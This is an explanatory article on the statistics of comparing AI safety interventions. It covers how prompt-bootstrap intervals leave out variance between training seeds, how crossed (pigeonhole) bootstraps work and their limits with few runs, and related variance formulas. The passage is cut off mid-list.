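# Comparing AI safety interventions across training seeds and prompt sets: what prompt-bootstrap intervals miss and how to plan a sound comparison

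## How safety interventions are compared and what an interval describes

A safety intervention is a change to an AI model, or to its training, that is meant to make the model behave more safely. Examples include extra training on refusals and rewarding safe answers during training. Researchers test an intervention by comparing models with and without it, usually by counting how often each group gives harmful answers to the same list of requests. They report the difference between the two percentages, often with a confidence interval, which is a range around the estimate that allows for chance. Chance affects the comparison at several points, and the interval allows only for those included in its calculation.

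### One comparison from start to finish

Most of this work concerns language models, programs that produce text in response to an input text called a prompt. Developers build them in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers adjust it so that it follows instructions, reasons at length or refuses dangerous requests. Both stages change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, and a checkpoint is the saved model it produces.

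A comparison needs at least two conditions, or arms. Suppose a team trains three models with its usual procedure (the baseline arm) and three more with a safety intervention added (the intervention arm). Each of the six runs has its own training seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training data. The team sends the same 400 harmful requests to each model and collects one response per request, which makes 1,200 responses per arm. A judge, either a person or another language model, labels 240 responses in the baseline arm and 180 in the intervention arm as harmful, and the rest as safe. The harmful-response rates are therefore 20% and 15%, and the estimated effect of the intervention is −5 percentage points.

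The team can also calculate the same figure prompt by prompt. For each prompt, it takes the share of harmful responses among the three intervention checkpoints and subtracts the share among the three baseline checkpoints. A prompt that drew harmful responses from all three baseline checkpoints and one intervention checkpoint scores 1/3 − 1, or −2/3. A prompt that all six refused scores 0. The average of the 400 differences is again −5 points, and the usual interval is calculated from these differences.

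The design is ordinary. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, describes the typical safety benchmark in the same terms (harmful requests, responses, a judge model and a harmful-response rate). Zhang uses the 400 requests of HarmBench, a public collection covering topics including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and copyright. Three training runs per arm is also realistic. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), which compares methods for keeping a model safe while it learns from partly poisoned data, used three seeds for each method, and *SafeEvo* (2026) used four, with 159 HarmBench prompts.

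Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from a real comparison in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small public model trained for mathematical reasoning, safer with a method called ESPG. At each of 300 iterations, the method makes 30 copies of the model with random noise in their weights, scores the copies' answers with a reward for safety and helpfulness, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored well, while a second term pulls them back towards their starting values. The team tested every checkpoint on 200 harmful prompts with eight responses to each, averaging the eight labels within a prompt and then averaging over prompts. The unsafe rate was 15.4% before ESPG and 9.9% after it, a difference of −5.5 points with a 95% interval from −7.6 to −3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 both supplied the training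 reward and judged the test, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's particular standards, a weakness of the design that is unrelated to chance.

### Where chance enters

Anyone who repeated such an experiment would get somewhat different percentages. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) lists four sources of variation that a comparison of classifiers, programs that sort items into classes, must handle: the choice of test items, the choice of training data, randomness inside the learning algorithm (a neural network starts from random weights) and random errors in the labels. Language models add a fifth, because one model can give different responses to the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) notes that this kind of noise was of little interest with earlier classifiers, which could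 typically make a single best prediction.

The earliest random choices come in pretraining. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, using the same recipe but different initial weights and data order. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, even though BERT is tiny by present standards. Few teams could afford to pretrain a current model even three times, so a common alternative is to start every arm from the same pretrained weights, as Latif and colleagues did. If the six runs in the example shared a pretrained model, their seeds would affect only post-training, and the six checkpoints could not show how another pretraining run might have changed the effect.

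The post-training seed fixes the order of the model's training examples and, in reward-based training, the random trials that are rewarded. In the ESPG method, it determines the noise in all 30 copies at every iteration.

The prompts are also a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite population and aims to estimate the average score over that population. Real test sets are seldom simple random samples. Many prompts belong to prompt families, groups that share a scenario, template or source, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family is likely to refuse the others. Four hundred prompts from 40 templates therefore provide less information than 400 unrelated ones.

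The next source of noise is response sampling. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, picking each piece at random according to probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely pieces. One answer drawn this way is a response sample. At temperature 0, the setting Zhang used, the model always picks the most likely piece. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the average score. It also doesn't always reduce the noise. Latif and colleagues ran the same checkpoints twice at temperature 0 with the same recorded settings, and GRPO, a rival training method, was 3.0 points worse than the baseline the first time and 5.5 points better the second. For their main analysis, they used eight responses per prompt instead.

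A language model used as a judge can give the same response a different score the second time. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score the same 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores (a measure of their spread around their mean) averaged 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1. Zhang found that the wording of the judge's instructions also affects the harmful-response rate, but a team chooses one wording for all arms, so repeating the study with that wording would not reveal its effect.

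### Standard errors, intervals and coverage

The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have over many repeats of the study. If the prompts are independent draws, the standard error of an average score can be estimated from a single study as the standard deviation of the prompt scores divided by the square root of the number of prompts. For scores of 0 and 1 with average p over n prompts, Miller simplifies this to √(p(1 − p)/n). If one baseline checkpoint gives harmful responses to 20% of 400 prompts, the standard error of that rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

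A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 16.1% to 23.9%. The 95% is a property of the method. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers calculate such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of the intervals, on average, will contain the true effect. That share is the method's coverage. An application is valid only if the statistical model behind the interval represents the real sources of variation. Otherwise, the true coverage of a nominal 95% interval can be well below 95%.

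A 95% confidence level describes how often a method's intervals would contain the truth over a long series of studies, not the probability that a particular computed interval contains it. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) illustrate the difference with a contrived method in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. The method takes two measurements and reports an interval containing every number if the first is larger than the second, and an interval containing no numbers otherwise. It covers the truth half the time, so it is a proper 50% confidence procedure, yet anyone who looks at the interval knows whether it contains the truth. Prompt intervals are better behaved, but the same distinction applies to them.

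Testing both arms on the same prompts helps a great deal in estimating the difference between them. Wang illustrates this with exams. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's questions may have been easier, but that can't explain the gap if both sat the same exam. Two checkpoints in the example, one from each arm, have standard errors of 2.0 and 1.8 points. Ignoring the pairing gives the difference a standard error of √(2.0² + 1.8²), or about 2.7 points, and an interval from −10.3 to +0.3. Miller's paired formula subtracts, under the square root, twice the product of the two standard errors and the correlation between the checkpoints' scores across prompts. If that correlation is 0.5, because both checkpoints tend to fail on the same requests, the same data give a standard error of 1.9 points and an interval from −8.7 to −1.3, which excludes zero.

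### The paired prompt bootstrap

Many safety papers compute their intervals with the bootstrap instead of a formula. Efron and Tibshirani reviewed the technique in *Bootstrap Methods for Standard Errors, Confidence Intervals, and Other Measures* (1986), and Koehn applied it to translation systems in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2004), with test sets of as few as 300 sentences. A team cannot collect 10,000 fresh sets of 400 prompts, so it draws imitation sets from the prompts it has. For the six checkpoints in the example, the procedure is as follows.

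1. Draw 400 prompts at random, with replacement, from the 400 in the test. Some prompts come up twice or more, and on average about 147 do not come up at all.
2. Keep together every result that belongs to a drawn prompt, meaning the labels from all six checkpoints. A prompt that comes up twice counts twice in both arms.
3. Recompute the harmful-response rate of each arm on the drawn set, and subtract the baseline rate from the intervention rate.
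4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 differences and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

The second step makes the bootstrap paired. Latif and colleagues followed the same scheme with 5,000 resamples and also kept each prompt's eight responses together. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) averaged each problem's result over three training seeds and then resampled the problems, which is equivalent to the steps above with three runs per arm.

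Suppose the 400 prompt-level differences in the example have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The formula gives a standard error of 30/√400 = 1.5 points and an interval from −7.9 to −2.1, and the bootstrap percentiles will be very close to these values. Miller therefore regards the bootstrap as unnecessary for a plain average over many independent prompts. It is more useful when the score is more complicated. For example, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an average of attack success rates over several benchmarks, and its bootstrap draws prompts separately within each benchmark before averaging.

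*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) notes about its own intervals that the number of resamples controls only how precisely the computer finds the percentiles. Going from 10,000 resamples to a million would leave the interval in the example about as wide, and only more prompts would reliably narrow it. Hesterberg (2014) also warns that percentile intervals contain the true value much too rarely in small samples, but this is a minor worry with 400 independent prompts.

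### Two effects behind one number

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, so it is undefined until we specify which quantity we are estimating. The −5 points in the example can estimate two different quantities.

B(s) is the harmful-response rate that a baseline run with seed s would have over the whole population of prompts, and I(s) is the corresponding rate for an intervention run. The checkpoint-level effect is the average of I(s) over the three seeds in the intervention arm minus the average of B(s) over the three seeds in the baseline arm, so it compares only the particular models trained for the test. The procedure-level effect is the same difference, but with each average taken over all the seeds the team might have used. Both effects cover the whole population of prompts rather than just the 400 in the test, but only the procedure-level effect also covers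 models beyond the six tested checkpoints.

This distinction is older than language models, and Dietterich illustrated it with two companies. One sells an instrument that classifies blood cells. It trains a classifier once, builds it into the product, and needs that classifier to be accurate. The other sells an email program that learns to filter junk from each user's own messages. Every customer will end up with a different filter, so the company has to choose a learning algorithm. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2018) separates a model, one configuration of weights, from a learning approach, which includes the architecture and optimisation method. Sellam and colleagues call these the artifact and the procedure.

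A company that is about to replace its chatbot with a retrained version has a checkpoint-level question. Its users will use one of two sets of weights, and it wants to know how the two compare on requests that were not in the test. A paper's claim that a training method reduces harmful responses raises a procedure-level question, because readers will apply the method in their own training runs, with other seeds, and may never use the paper's checkpoints.

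A similar choice exists for prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed questions of a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Fixed questions are occasionally the right target, as in Wang's example of a driving-theory test with a published list of questions. Harmful requests have no such list, so both effects above refer to the wider population.

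The checkpoint-level and procedure-level effects can differ considerably. If an intervention does nothing on average, but its three training runs happen to get favourable seeds, the procedure-level effect is zero even though the three checkpoints are safer than the three baseline ones on both old and new prompts. A company that released one of those checkpoints might still benefit its users.

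## What a bootstrap over prompts leaves out

The prompt interval in the example, from −7.9 to −2.1, does not account for variation between training seeds. How much this matters depends on how much the harmful-response rate varies between runs of the same procedure. To calculate the loss of coverage, we need to separate the sources of variation in each score and work out how each affects the estimated difference.

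### The parts of a score

Every run in the example answers every prompt, a layout that statisticians call crossed. They usually describe such data with a random-effects model, which treats both the runs and the prompts as draws from larger populations. Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, applies one to film ratings, where each rating is the sum of an overall mean, a customer effect, a film effect and an error. A comparison of two arms needs more terms:

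score = arm mean + run effect + prompt effect + arm-by-prompt effect + run-by-prompt effect + response noise

- The arm mean is the harmful-response rate of a procedure, averaged over all the seeds a team might use and all the prompts in the population. The difference between the two arm means is the procedure-level effect.
- The run effect is the distance between one run's rate, over the whole population of prompts, and its arm mean. If the baseline procedure averages 20% and one seed produces a model with a rate of 23%, that run's effect is +3 points.
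- The prompt effect is the amount by which a prompt draws more or fewer harmful responses than average from both arms.
- The arm-by-prompt effect is a prompt's extra difficulty or ease for one arm. An intervention might prevent most harmful answers about weapons and do nothing about copyright.
- The run-by-prompt effect is particular to one checkpoint and one prompt, as when one of three checkpoints tends to comply with a request that the other two refuse.
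- Response noise is the gap between a single response's label and that checkpoint's average on the prompt. It includes any random error by the judge.

Each effect averages zero over its population and has a variance, written σ²(run), σ²(prompt) and so on. The derivation uses averages and variances and does not require normally distributed data, so it works for 0/1 labels. It assumes independent runs and independent prompts, so prompts from shared families require an adjustment. For brevity, it also assumes that both arms have the same variances. If they differ, the sum of the two arms' variances replaces each "2σ²" below.

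### The variance of the estimated difference

Suppose each arm has S runs, both arms use the same P prompts, and each checkpoint gives K responses to each prompt. The derivation needs only two rules. Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n, and subtracting one independent quantity from another adds their variances.

Each arm's rate includes the average of S run effects, which has variance σ²(run)/S. Run effects therefore contribute 2σ²(run)/S to the variance of the difference between the two arms. Adding prompts does not reduce this contribution, because a run effect is the same on every prompt.

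Both arms are tested on the same prompts, so the average prompt effect is the same in both rates and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which is the benefit of pairing.

An arm-by-prompt effect takes one value per prompt in each arm, common to all the runs in that arm, so it contributes 2σ²(arm×prompt)/P. Extra runs do not reduce it. Run-by-prompt effects take SP separate values in each arm, and response noise takes SPK. Adding everything up gives

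variance = 2σ²(run)/S + 2σ²(arm×prompt)/P + 2[σ²(run×prompt) + σ²(response)/K]/(SP)

The prompt bootstrap resamples P numbers, the differences between the two arms on each prompt. If lucky seeds lower the intervention arm's rate by 2 points, all 400 differences shift by −2. This shifts their average but not their spread, and the bootstrap's standard error depends only on the spread. The bootstrap therefore estimates every term in the formula except 2σ²(run)/S.

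Resampling the 1,200 individual responses in each arm as if they were independent would not recover the missing term. Owen derives the variance that this bootstrap produces for a single table of data. By his formula, with 3 runs and 400 prompts, it captures 1/600 of the variance due to runs and about a third of the variance due to prompts. He points out that a bootstrap that fails for a simple average cannot be trusted for more complicated statistics.

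### Coverage in the running example

The prompt standard error in the example is 1.5 points. If the run effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and each arm has three runs, the missing variance term is 2 × 9/3 = 6, which alone gives a standard error of √6, or 2.45 points. The full standard error is then √(1.5² + 6) = 2.87 points, and the interval around the −5-point estimate becomes −10.6 to +0.6, which no longer excludes zero.

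The prompt interval extends 1.96 × 1.5 = 2.94 points on either side of the estimate, so it contains the procedure-level effect only when the estimate falls within 2.94 points of that effect. This distance is 2.94/2.87 = 1.02 times the full standard error. If the estimate is normally distributed, the interval contains the effect in about 69% of studies. When the intervention has no effect on average, the other 31% of studies would report a "significant" change in safety.

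The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of prompts, with the same six runs and the same estimate of −5.

| Prompts | Prompt standard error | Full standard error | Prompt interval | Coverage of the procedure-level effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00 | 3.87 | −10.9 to +0.9 | 87% |
| 400 | 1.50 | 2.87 | −7.9 to −2.1 | 69% |
| 4,000 | 0.47 | 2.49 | −5.9 to −4.1 | 29% |
| 40,000 | 0.15 | 2.45 | −5.3 to −4.7 | 10% |

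These figures depend on the assumed run standard deviation. At 400 prompts, coverage would be 91% if it were 1 point and 50% if it were 5 points, so a team has to estimate the actual value by retraining. The calculation also treats this value as known. Estimating it from three runs per arm would require an interval even wider than −10.6 to +0.6.

### Why more prompts or more averaging cannot repair it

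Going from 400 prompts to 4,000 lowers the full standard error from 2.87 to 2.49. With these six runs, adding more prompts can never bring it below 2.45, yet the prompt interval keeps shrinking towards zero width. The larger test's interval is therefore more misleading than the smaller test's if readers take it to describe the training procedure.

Extra responses per prompt have the same drawback. The prompt-level differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, so their variance is 900. Suppose 300 of this comes from arm-by-prompt effects, 200 from run-by-prompt effects and 400 from response noise. With eight responses per prompt instead of one, the response noise falls to 50 and the total to 550. The prompt standard error drops from 1.5 to 1.17, but the full standard error drops only from 2.87 to 2.72, and coverage falls to about 60%.

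Wang gives a real example of how much averaging over checkpoints can increase the precision of a prompt bootstrap. Two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and a paired bootstrap over 500 software tasks put the difference between them at 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints from each run raised this to 3.5. This made the comparison of those two runs more precise, but the five checkpoints in each arm came from one run and shared its history, so there was still only one independent run per arm.

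Averaging over several seeds before resampling the prompts improves the estimate, since the run term has S in its denominator, but the interval still contains no information about the size of that term. In the example, the baseline arm has 240 harmful responses. They could be divided equally among the three checkpoints (80 each, or 20%) or unequally (68, 80 and 92, or 17%, 20% and 23%). We can turn the first pattern into the second by exchanging labels between checkpoints within the same prompt. Each prompt's average stays the same, so all 400 differences do too. The bootstrap therefore returns an identical interval, even though only the unequal pattern is evidence that seeds matter.

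Results from a driving simulator show how far apart the two kinds of interval can be. In *SceneFactory-3D*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) used three procedures, with four seeds each, to train driving policies, which are programs that control a vehicle's speed and steering. They tested every policy on 1,024 simulated scenes, which serve as the prompts, in which twelve vehicles approach a closed lane. They then made a stretch of road slippery, with a friction coefficient of 0.18, and measured the change in the share of vehicles that got past the closure safely.

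The slippery road lowered that share for all twelve policies, by 6 to 90 percentage points, and every policy's bootstrap interval over scenes excluded zero. When Zhu and colleagues calculated intervals across the four seeds instead, the interval for each of the three procedures included zero. The average losses were 57, 49 and 26 points, and the interval for the last ran from a loss of 59 points to a gain of 6. Policies trained by the same procedure differed by 41 to 76 points. The team concluded that one policy per method "could have produced any ordering". Seeds may well matter less for harmful-response rates in language models than for crashes on a slippery road, but here a test with a thousand scenes did not remove the uncertainty from seeds.

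### Arms that start from the same base checkpoints

The formula assumes that all the runs are independent. In practice, the two arms often start from the same base checkpoints, which removes part of the run effect from the difference. To see how much, we can divide the run variance into a part from the base checkpoint and a part from post-training:

σ²(run) = σ²(base) + σ²(post-training)

Suppose a team has three base checkpoints from separate pretraining runs and applies both the baseline and the intervention procedure to each. A base checkpoint that is unusually prone to harmful answers raises the rate in both arms, so its effect cancels in the difference between arms, as a prompt effect does. If the base accounts for 6 of the 9 squared points of run variance, the run term falls from 2 × 9/3 = 6 to 2 × 3/3 = 2. The full standard error is then 2.06, and the interval is −9.0 to −1.0, which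 excludes zero. The prompt interval's coverage rises to about 85%.

The cancellation is complete only if the intervention works equally well on every base checkpoint. Otherwise, an arm-by-base effect adds 2σ²(arm×base)/S to the variance. In Zhu and colleagues' study, two of the procedures continued training from the policies that the third had produced, so every seed had one parent and two descendants. On a normal road, nine of the twelve policies got at least 96% of vehicles past the closure. The other three, a parent and its two descendants, got only 28% to 53% past, because a weaving vehicle rolled over in nearly every scene. Comparing procedures within a seed removes much of the effect of that parent's weakness. But the benefit of an intervention can also vary by parent. The two continued procedures differed only in whether the policy received information about the road ahead, and on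 the slippery road that information improved the result by 72 points for one parent, 13 for another and almost nothing for a third. The average benefit therefore remained unresolved even with a paired comparison.

When all the runs start from one public model, as Latif and colleagues' runs did, the base effect cancels, but the arm-by-base effect shifts the whole comparison by a single unknown amount that can't be estimated from the study's own data. Such a study can support a claim about an intervention applied to that base model, but a claim about other base models requires testing more of them.

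Using the same seed number in both arms is a much weaker form of matching. The seed may give both runs the same data order or random starting values, but the intervention changes the examples or rewards, and the runs can soon diverge. A team would have to check the correlation between paired runs to see whether any of the post-training variation cancels.

### When the prompt interval is the right one

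The prompt bootstrap is a valid method for the checkpoint-level effect. That effect includes the average run effects of the six checkpoints, so the interval from −7.9 to −2.1 omits no term and has about 95% coverage. The 69% figure comes from using the interval for a different quantity.

Generalizability theory, a framework in psychology for judging how far test scores carry over to new conditions, has a rule for this choice. It
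 treats each source of variation as a facet. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* explains that researchers treat a facet as random if they want to generalise beyond the levels they observed, and as fixed if they don't need to. A company choosing between its current chatbot and a finished replacement doesn't need to generalise to other runs. Adding run variance would widen its interval to account for runs that don't affect its decision. The same is true of a regulator auditing a released model, or a team checking whether an update has made a product less safe.

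The defence holds only if the tested checkpoint is the one people will use. If the company retrains on newer data after the test, the released model has a new run effect that the old interval does not account for. An average over three checkpoints is also a poor guide to any one of them, so a company that plans to release one should calculate the interval for that checkpoint alone.

Picking the best of the three checkpoints also makes its measured rate look too low. With the variances used above, run-by-prompt effects and response noise give each checkpoint's measured rate a standard error of 1.5 points relative to the others. Even if all three were equally safe, the lowest measured rate would be about 1.3 points too low on average. An interval calculated from the same prompts would be centred on that underestimate, so the company needs to test the checkpoint it picked on fresh prompts.

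Research papers usually have the opposite problem, because most of them are about methods. A prompt interval can support the claim that three particular checkpoints give fewer harmful responses than three others, but it isn't enough by itself to support the claim that the method reduces harmful responses.

*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* compared mathematics models trained on problems that shared a solution method with the test problems to models trained on problems that shared a topic with them. Its methods section states that the intervals are conditional on the trained checkpoints and leave out seed variation. The title and conclusion are about the two ways of choosing training problems in general, so they make a broader claim than the intervals support.

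The claim still holds in this case, because the paper also reports each seed's result, and all 30 combinations of model, seed and problem collection favoured the shared solution method by at least 7.4 points. In one of the more variable cases, Gemma-3-4B on the second collection, the three seeds gave advantages of 15.1, 10.6 and 13.1 points, and the reported interval for the average is 11.2 to 14.8. The spread between the seeds gives a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with about 0.9 from the problems. Combining the two widens the interval to roughly 9.9 to 16.1, which slightly overstates the uncertainty because both figures include some of the same noise. Each checkpoint also serves once as the shared-method model and once as the shared-topic model, for different test problems, so if a seed makes a model better at everything, that effect cancels out. The general conclusion rests on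 these seed-level results and on an effect much larger than the uncertainty, a margin that a safety intervention worth 5 points would not have under the run effects assumed above.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have argued about the same mistake since the 1960s, when the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman pointed it out. Herbert Clark named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates it with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. The first reports that one brain region responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. The second limits this finding to the six words in the experiment, listing three nouns, such as "chair", and three verbs, such as "run". Almost every researcher would prefer the first title, but the usual analysis treated only the participants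 as a sample, so it supported only the second.

A prompt bootstrap allows for new prompts but not for new training runs, which reverses the psychologists' mistake of allowing for new participants but not for new words. The arithmetic is the same. Westfall and colleagues simulated experiments in which responses varied moderately between stimuli, and compared the usual analysis with one that allowed for this variation. The correct analysis reduced the standardised effect, meaning the effect divided by its uncertainty, by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. The usual analysis therefore overstated the effect more when researchers added participants without adding stimuli. Adding prompts without adding training runs has the same result. In the running example, the estimate is 3.3 prompt standard errors from zero but only 1.7 full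 standard errors. With 4,000 prompts, these figures become 10.5 and 2.0.

Clark's remedy was a statistic called minF′. A researcher calculates one test statistic with participants as the sample (F1) and another with items as the sample (F2), then divides their product by their sum. In the running example, the statistic is (5/1.5)² = 11.1 over prompts and (5/2.45)² = 4.2 over runs, which combine to give 3.0. This equals (5/2.87)², where 2.87 is the square root of the two variances added together. Combining the statistics can change a conclusion. Schuurman's (2011) seminar slides describe an experiment on repetition in which the effect was significant over participants and marginal over items, but had a p-value of 0.195 by minF′.

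Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated several tests and found that F1 or F2 alone could produce false positives at ten times the intended rate or more in extreme cases. But they also found that the remedy, minF′, was very conservative, meaning it too often missed real effects, when items varied little or participants responded to the treatment in much the same way. One reason is that F1 and F2 both contain the leftover noise, so minF′ counts it twice by combining them.

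Clark's critique changed how researchers analysed language experiments, but Raaijmakers and colleagues argued in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (1999) that many had misunderstood it. As Schuurman summarises the objection, Clark's argument assumes that researchers draw the words for each condition randomly and independently, but they often match the words on features such as length, or rotate them so that every word appears in every condition. Careful matching or rotation removes most of the bias, and the ordinary analysis over participants is then good enough.

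Sharing base checkpoints between arms helps for the same reason as rotating words between conditions. The objection about random sampling is weaker for training runs, because a team can easily draw seeds at random, whereas nobody draws words at random from a language. The random-sampling assumption then holds almost exactly unless the team discards runs it dislikes. Post-training randomness also has no obvious feature to match on.

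In *The Generalizability Crisis*, Tal Yarkoni later extended the argument from words to tasks, experimenters, settings and other factors that psychologists' verbal claims cover but their statistical models leave out. Yarkoni argued that each omitted factor makes the reported uncertainty too small. Critics replied that scientists usually propose a general hypothesis first and then test it, so a test does not have to represent every situation the hypothesis covers. They also objected that the list of possible factors is endless, and that a model including all of them would give results too uncertain to be informative. On their view, researchers should include a factor when they have good reason to expect it to change the result. Some studies of vision and hearing treat even their participants as fixed, because the researchers expect one person's eyes or ears to work much like another's.

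By this narrower standard, the analysis needs to include training runs only if they differ enough to matter, and a team can calculate that threshold from the variance formula. If the run standard deviation in the example were 0.5 points, the prompt interval would cover the procedure-level effect 94% of the time, and a team could safely leave runs out. It cannot safely do so when the standard deviation is 3 points. A team can find out how much its runs vary only by retraining the models.

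## Resampling training runs as well as prompts, and the trouble with few runs

A team that has trained several models per arm can resample the training runs along with the prompts. This method, called a crossed bootstrap, gives an interval meant to cover the procedure-level effect. It works well with many runs and many prompts. With only three runs per arm, which is common in safety research, it is less reliable, and a simple test on the runs' average scores is often better.

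### The crossed bootstrap step by step

For the six checkpoints and 400 prompts in the example, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw three runs at random, with replacement, from the three baseline runs. Separately, draw three from the three intervention runs.
2. Draw 400 prompts with replacement, and use these same prompts for every run in both arms.
3. Keep the labels where the drawn runs and the drawn prompts meet. A run that comes up twice counts twice, and so does a prompt.
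4. Recompute the harmful-response rate of each arm from these labels, and subtract the baseline rate from the intervention rate.
5. Repeat the first four steps 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

Owen calls this the pigeonhole bootstrap, after a model that Cornfield and Tukey used in 1956 to study experiments with crossed factors. He arranges the data in a table, which here would have one row per run and one column per prompt, then resamples the rows and columns independently and keeps the cells where they intersect. Every label in a resampled table therefore comes from an answer that a checkpoint actually gave, so the team does not have to fit a random-effects model or simulate answers from new runs.

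The shared draw of prompts in step 2 keeps the comparison paired, as in the prompt bootstrap. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026), a study of models that mark spans of text, applies one draw of test sentences to all seeds and models for this reason. When prompts come in families, the team should draw whole families.

Sellam and colleagues developed the same idea for their 25 BERT models and called it the Multi-Bootstrap. It also handles a second layer of training. If a team fine-tunes each pretrained model five times, the Multi-Bootstrap resamples the pretrained models and averages over all five fine-tuning runs for each one drawn. These averages already vary with the randomness in fine-tuning, so resampling the pretrained models captures that variation too. The method also gives a one-sided p-value, which is the share of bootstrap samples where the difference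 has the wrong sign.

### Paired, unpaired and single-baseline versions

The steps above are the unpaired version, which suits arms whose runs have nothing in common. Sellam and colleagues recommend a paired version when the team applies an intervention to existing checkpoints. Suppose base checkpoints A, B and C each produce one baseline model and one intervention model. The paired version draws the base checkpoints once and uses that draw in both arms, so if A comes up twice and C once, both arms count A's model twice and C's once. The effects of the base checkpoints then cancel when the arms are compared. An unpaired analysis of the same models would draw separately for each arm, so its interval would include variation between base checkpoints that the design had removed, and would usually be too wide.

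The unpaired version assumes that the errors in the two arms are uncorrelated. Sellam and colleagues consider this safe because the method is conservative unless the correlation is negative, which they see little reason to expect. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) tested the assumption on public collections of trained models. In two comparisons of small image classifiers, they matched ten runs per arm by seed number and found correlations of −0.23 and −0.44 between the accuracies of matched runs. With ten pairs, neither differs clearly from zero. These results give no sign that sharing a seed number makes two runs alike, so a team that wants the benefits of pairing should share base checkpoints across arms.

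When the baseline is a single released model that nobody can retrain, Sellam and colleagues advise bootstrapping only the intervention arm and reporting where the baseline's score falls relative to the resulting interval. This comparison can't account for how much the baseline's score would vary across training runs.

### Why no bootstrap is exact for crossed data

McCullagh's *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (2000) proves that no method of this kind gives a consistent estimate of the variance of a crossed table's average, meaning one that is guaranteed to become accurate as the table grows. The proof covers any method that fills a new table with cells from the real one, choosing them by a rule that ignores their values. Owen and Eckles's *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order* (2012) puts the result in terms of bias, with no resampling method from a very broad class giving an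 unbiased estimate of this variance.

The bias result holds because only one symmetric formula of the usual sum-of-squares kind estimates the variance without bias, and no bootstrap can match it in every table. The formula calculates one variance from the spread between the row averages and another from the spread between the column averages, adds them, and subtracts the part they share. The subtraction is necessary because leftover noise in the cells affects both spreads, the same double counting that made minF′ conservative. Subtracting can produce a negative number, but a bootstrap variance can never be negative because it is the variance of a set of actual numbers.

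McCullagh notes that the subtraction formula works well in large tables, so the theorem limits resampling but does not make the variance impossible to estimate.

Owen calculated how far off the bootstrap is. Let N be the number of labels in one arm's table, and let σ²(A), σ²(B) and σ²(E) be the variances of the run effects, the prompt effects and the leftover noise. Let ν(A) be the number of labels that come from the same run as a given label (including itself), averaged over all labels, and ν(B) the corresponding number for prompts. The variance of the table's average, and the estimates from the two bootstraps, are then

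true variance = [ν(A)σ²(A) + ν(B)σ²(B) + σ²(E)]/N

naive bootstrap ≈ [σ²(A) + σ²(B) + σ²(E)]/N

pigeonhole bootstrap ≈ [(ν(A) + 2)σ²(A) + (ν(B) + 2)σ²(B) + 3σ²(E)]/N

The naive bootstrap resamples individual labels. In Owen's film data, with 100 million ratings, ν is about 56,200 for films and 646 for customers. The naive bootstrap therefore understates the films' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 56,200, while the pigeonhole bootstrap overstates it by 2 parts in 56,200. The pigeonhole bootstrap also triples the leftover noise, which enters through the rows, the columns and their combination. In a large table, this noise is usually a tiny part of the total, so tripling it makes the interval only slightly too wide, which statisticians call mildly conservative. Owen used the method to check that Netflix customers gave ratings about 0.02 stars higher on Sundays than on Tuesdays,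 a gap eight times its bootstrap standard deviation.

The overstatement grows with the number of factors a team resamples. Owen and Eckles show that resampling k factors multiplies the noise specific to their combination by about 2^k − 1, which is 3 for runs and prompts, and 7 if the team also resamples judges.

### What changes with three runs

Owen's approximations ignore terms of the size 1/S and 1/P, where S is the number of runs and P the number of prompts. With 400 prompts, 1/P is negligible, but with three runs 1/S is a third. McCullagh gives the exact multipliers for a complete table. On average, the crossed bootstrap multiplies

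- the run variance by (S − 1)/S,
- the prompt variance by (P − 1)/P, and
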